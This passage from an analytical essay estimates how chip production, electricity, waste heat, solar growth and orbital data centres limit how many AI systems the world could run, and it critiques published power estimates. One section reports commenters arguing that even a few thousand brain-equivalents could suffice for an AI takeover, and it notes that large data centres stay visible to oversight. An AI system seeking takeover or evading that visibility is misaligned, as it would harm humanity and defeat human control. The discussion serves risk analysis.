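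ASML ships about 70 EUV scanners a year, and Longport, a broker's news service, reports that ASML will struggle to ship more than 100 a year by the end of the decade. If shipments rise steadily to 100 in 2030, about 700 scanners will be in use that year. If half of them were used to make AI chips, they could supply 100 gigawatts of new chips a year. That is far more than the 20 gigawatts or so that Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, expected the United States to add in 2026. Even at 100 gigawatts a year, supplying 1,000 gigawatts would take ten years.

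More money probably wouldn't speed up scanner production much. By Patel's figures, $1.2 billion of scanners can make the chips for a $50 billion data centre, so buyers already have a strong reason to pay for more. But each scanner is the size of a bus and has hundreds of thousands of parts, many from specialised suppliers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point to the chip shortage that began in 2020, which cost carmakers an estimated $210 billion in revenue in 2021. Chip makers still took about three years to catch up, even though cars use only a tenth of the world's chips, mostly older types.

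A single developer can make up for inefficient chips by buying more chips and power, but the world can't, because its supply of both grows slowly. Worldwide, doubling chip efficiency would allow twice as many AIs. If chips became 40% more efficient each year and the power needed per AI fell accordingly, a gigawatt would run 29 times as many AIs after ten years.

### A cap set by the world's electricity

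In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell wrote that the world's power supply couldn't support much more neural-network computation than all living human brains perform together. He thought this would limit a fast takeoff that relied on GPUs.

Cannell's claim still holds for current chips. If all the world's electricity went to Rubin chips running at a fifth of their rated speed, they would do 5 × 10^24 FLOP/s. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, that is the equivalent of 5 billion brains, somewhat fewer than there are people. But if conventional chips achieved the 120- to 155-fold improvement in energy efficiency that seems physically possible, the same electricity could run the equivalent of over 600 billion brains. Cannell expected brain-like chips to eventually cut each agent's power use to about 10 watts, which would allow up to a trillion agents.

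Sharma uses similar arithmetic to argue that physical capacity isn't the limit. He assumes 10^12 FLOP per joule and 10^16 FLOP/s per brain, so each AI would use 10 kilowatts and the world's total energy supply could run about 2 billion of them. Data centres used only 0.24% of that energy in 2024, so he concludes that the number of AIs depends mainly on how much energy people choose to give them. His estimate of 2 billion is too high, because most of the energy is fuel for engines, furnaces and boilers, and power plants lose much of a fuel's energy when they turn it into electricity. The electricity the world generates now could run 360 million of his AIs.

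The table shows how much these arguments depend on the power assumed for each AI. The last row uses figures from *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, which Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan published in 2023.

| Estimate | Power per AI | AIs the world's electricity could run |
|---|---|---|
| Cannell, brain-like chips | 10 W | 360 billion |
| Cannell, GPUs | 1 kW | 3.6 billion |
| Sharma | 10 kW | 360 million |
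| Byrnes's server | 20 kW | 180 million |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 hardware | 1 GW | 3,600 |
| Stiefel and Coggan | 320,000 GW | a hundredth of one |

### The Erasi equation

Stiefel and Coggan wanted to know how much power a superintelligence would need. They call their formula the Erasi equation:

power = power of a brain × relative inefficiency of computers × number of people to match × superiority over them

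The estimate assumes that a human brain uses 12 watts. Its figure for the inefficiency of computers comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss programme that simulated parts of a mouse brain in great biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons drew 270 kilowatts and took over eight hours for each second of brain activity. A human brain has 10,000 times as many neurons, so the estimate multiplies the power by 10,000 to get 2.7 gigawatts. It then multiplies that result by 30,000 because the simulation ran about 30,000 times slower than real time.

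They then assume that a superintelligence must outperform all 8 billion people combined by a factor of three, the ratio of human to chimpanzee brain size. By this estimate, it would need 7.8 × 10^24 watts, about 45 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. If it had to outperform only one person by the same factor, it would still need 9.7 × 10^14 watts, or 270 times the world's electricity.

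Both results are four times too high even on their own assumptions, because they use a ratio of 900 million between 2.7 gigawatts and 12 watts, and the correct ratio is 225 million. But correcting this barely changes the argument. The high totals come mainly from assuming that an AI must do as much computation as a detailed simulation of every neuron. Simulating a human brain this way at full speed would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP/s, over 400 million times Carlsmith's central estimate.

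Stiefel and Coggan accept that an AI needn't copy the brain's structure, and suggest that leaving out biological detail might save a factor of 1,000. But they maintain that the AI would have to do the same amount of computation. Sandberg had already argued in 2016 that a newly designed AI could skip most of the brain's nerve signals.

The performance of AI agents in 2026 supports Sandberg's view, at least for software work. These agents complete day-long tasks using an average of 125 watts to 7.5 kilowatts, while simulating a brain at full speed on Blue Brain's hardware would need 81,000 gigawatts. Stiefel and Coggan wouldn't count this as human-level intelligence, because they require a machine to match the highest human abilities. But they offer no evidence that those abilities take ten billion times as much power as writing software.

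The comparison with chimpanzees also shows that brain size is a poor measure of ability. Three chimpanzees together have as much brain tissue as one person, but they can't do a person's job.

Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, repeat the estimate that mimicking a human brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. They use it to argue for more research on efficient, brain-inspired hardware, which would be useful even if the estimate is wrong.

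### Waste heat

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered whether cheap fusion power could make very inefficient AIs affordable. They calculated that 100 million AIs at 1 gigawatt each would use 10^17 watts, the same order of magnitude as all the sunlight reaching Earth, and that the heat would make the planet uninhabitable.

They are right about the heat. Computers turn practically all the electricity they use into heat. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its whole surface, and radiates the same amount back into space. Another 10^17 watts would add 196 watts per square metre. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so the planet would have to warm until

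new temperature ÷ old temperature = (436 ÷ 240)^(1/4) ≈ 1.16

The temperature at which the Earth radiates is about 255 kelvin, so this means more than 40 degrees of warming.

A billion AIs at 1 megawatt each would add 2 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, less than the roughly 2.7 that human activity had already added by 2019, mostly through greenhouse gases. At 20 kilowatts each, they would add 0.04. Solar power would add less heat than fusion, because the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway. Waste heat therefore becomes a limit only at hundreds of times the world's present electricity use.

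The gigawatt per AI comes from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate that a brain does up to 10^21 FLOP/s. At Carlsmith's central estimate, 100 million AIs on Rubins would draw only 70 gigawatts. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders didn't expect anyone to run 100 million AIs that each drew a gigawatt. They also considered a case in which each AI needed 10^16 to 10^18 FLOP/s and chips became 100 times as efficient as the H100. To do a tenth of the world's work, about 250 million AIs would then need 30 to 3,000 gigawatts, or 120 watts to 12 kilowatts each. The upper end would still use most of the world's present electricity, but it wouldn't overheat the planet.

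### Whether a billion AIs would be needed

A commenter called Yonadav took Cannell's cap to mean that an intelligence explosion would stall at around a billion brain-equivalents until AI could greatly increase the world's energy supply. During the stall, AI would have about the collective intelligence of human civilisation, though with much better coordination.

Kokotajlo replied that a billion wasn't a meaningful number, because humanity would be past "the point of no return" long before AI reached it. He also thought counting brains was misleading. He pointed out that SpaceX's staff consume as many calories as a similar number of high-school students, but nobody would call the two groups roughly equivalent. Byrnes noted that Hitler and Stalin had only one brain each, and thought even 5,000 brain-equivalents would be enough for an AI takeover.

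There is more than enough electricity for Kokotajlo's scenario. AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough to run 30 million AIs at 1 kilowatt each or 1.5 million at 20 kilowatts. Whether a million AIs could change the world decisively depends on how capable they are, which an energy calculation doesn't measure. Cannell agreed that a smaller number of minds with more experience than a human might have a strong advantage.

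Yonadav also saw a benefit in the need for so much power, since it would make a dangerous project easier to notice. Kokotajlo agreed that a supercomputer couldn't be hidden from power companies, but he had never expected AGI to come from a secret project in a basement. Epoch AI now tracks large data centres using satellite images and building permits, which suggests Yonadav was right about how visible they would be.

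### More solar power and AI-run factories

AI might also raise the cap by helping to build power plants and factories. Solar power has the best record of fast growth. If world solar capacity kept growing by a third each year from its 2024 level, the world would add the 5,000 gigawatts of panels that a billion 1-kilowatt AIs need in about four years. However, homes and other industries would need most of those panels. Byrnes expected chips to be much harder to scale up than solar cells, and the growth rates above support that view.

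Land becomes a problem at higher power levels. A billion AIs at 20 kilowatts each would need solar panels on about 3 million square kilometres, almost the area of India. At 1 megawatt each, the panels would cover all the land on Earth.

AI-run industry could in principle speed up the supply of everything, including chips. If AIs did the engineering and robots did the physical work, a shortage of workers would no longer limit construction, and each factory could help build the next. Going from 30 gigawatts of AI to 1,000 takes about five doublings, and reaching 20,000 takes between nine and ten. The number of EUV scanners in use has doubled in a little over three years, so five doublings at that pace would take about 16 years. If AI-run industry doubled every year, the same five doublings would take five years.

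Doubling much faster than that would be difficult even with unlimited labour. A solar panel takes roughly a year to produce the energy used to make it, so an industry that ran entirely on its own panels couldn't grow much faster. Some commenters on *Brain Efficiency* imagined quicker routes, such as self-replicating robots in space or an AI that used a DNA printer to make nanotechnology within a day, but nobody has shown that either is possible.

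Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that industry could speed up so much by 2043. Companies can build many factories at once, but a machine can't be built until the machines that make its parts exist. A new chip factory takes three to five years to build, and Tesla took 13 years from launching its first car to making a million cars in a year. People run these industries, so the examples don't show how fast AI and robots could build, but they do show how many separate steps AI would have to speed up.

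Existing factories are only a partial precedent. For years, the Japanese company FANUC has used robots to build other robots, sometimes for weeks without workers present, but people still design the products, supply the materials and repair the machines. Elon Musk plans to build his own chip plant, the "TeraFab", according to Kandek. It could increase the chip supply, but it would need scanners from ASML like any other plant.

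### Data centres in orbit

Putting data centres in space would avoid the limits on land and waste heat. A satellite in a suitable orbit gets sunlight almost all the time, so a panel there produces several times as much energy as one on the ground. Generating a gigawatt in orbit would take about 3 square kilometres of panels at 25% efficiency. The satellites would also need large radiators, because there is no air or water to carry heat away. A radiator at 60 °C gives off about 1,250 watts per square metre, counting both sides, so a gigawatt of computing needs roughly 0.8 square kilometres of radiators.

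Companies have tested data centres in space only on a tiny scale. In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with one H100 chip and used it to run a small Google language model and train an even smaller one. Google has tested how well its TPUs withstand radiation and planned to launch two prototype satellites with the company Planet by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. For comparison, the International Space Station's solar panels provide about 100 kilowatts, a ten-thousandth of a gigawatt.

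Patel doesn't expect GPUs in space this decade, and he thinks the United States can solve its power problem on the ground. Orbital data centres would need just as many wafers and EUV scanners as those on Earth. They would become much more useful if the world could make hundreds of gigawatts of chips a year but had trouble finding land or electricity for them.
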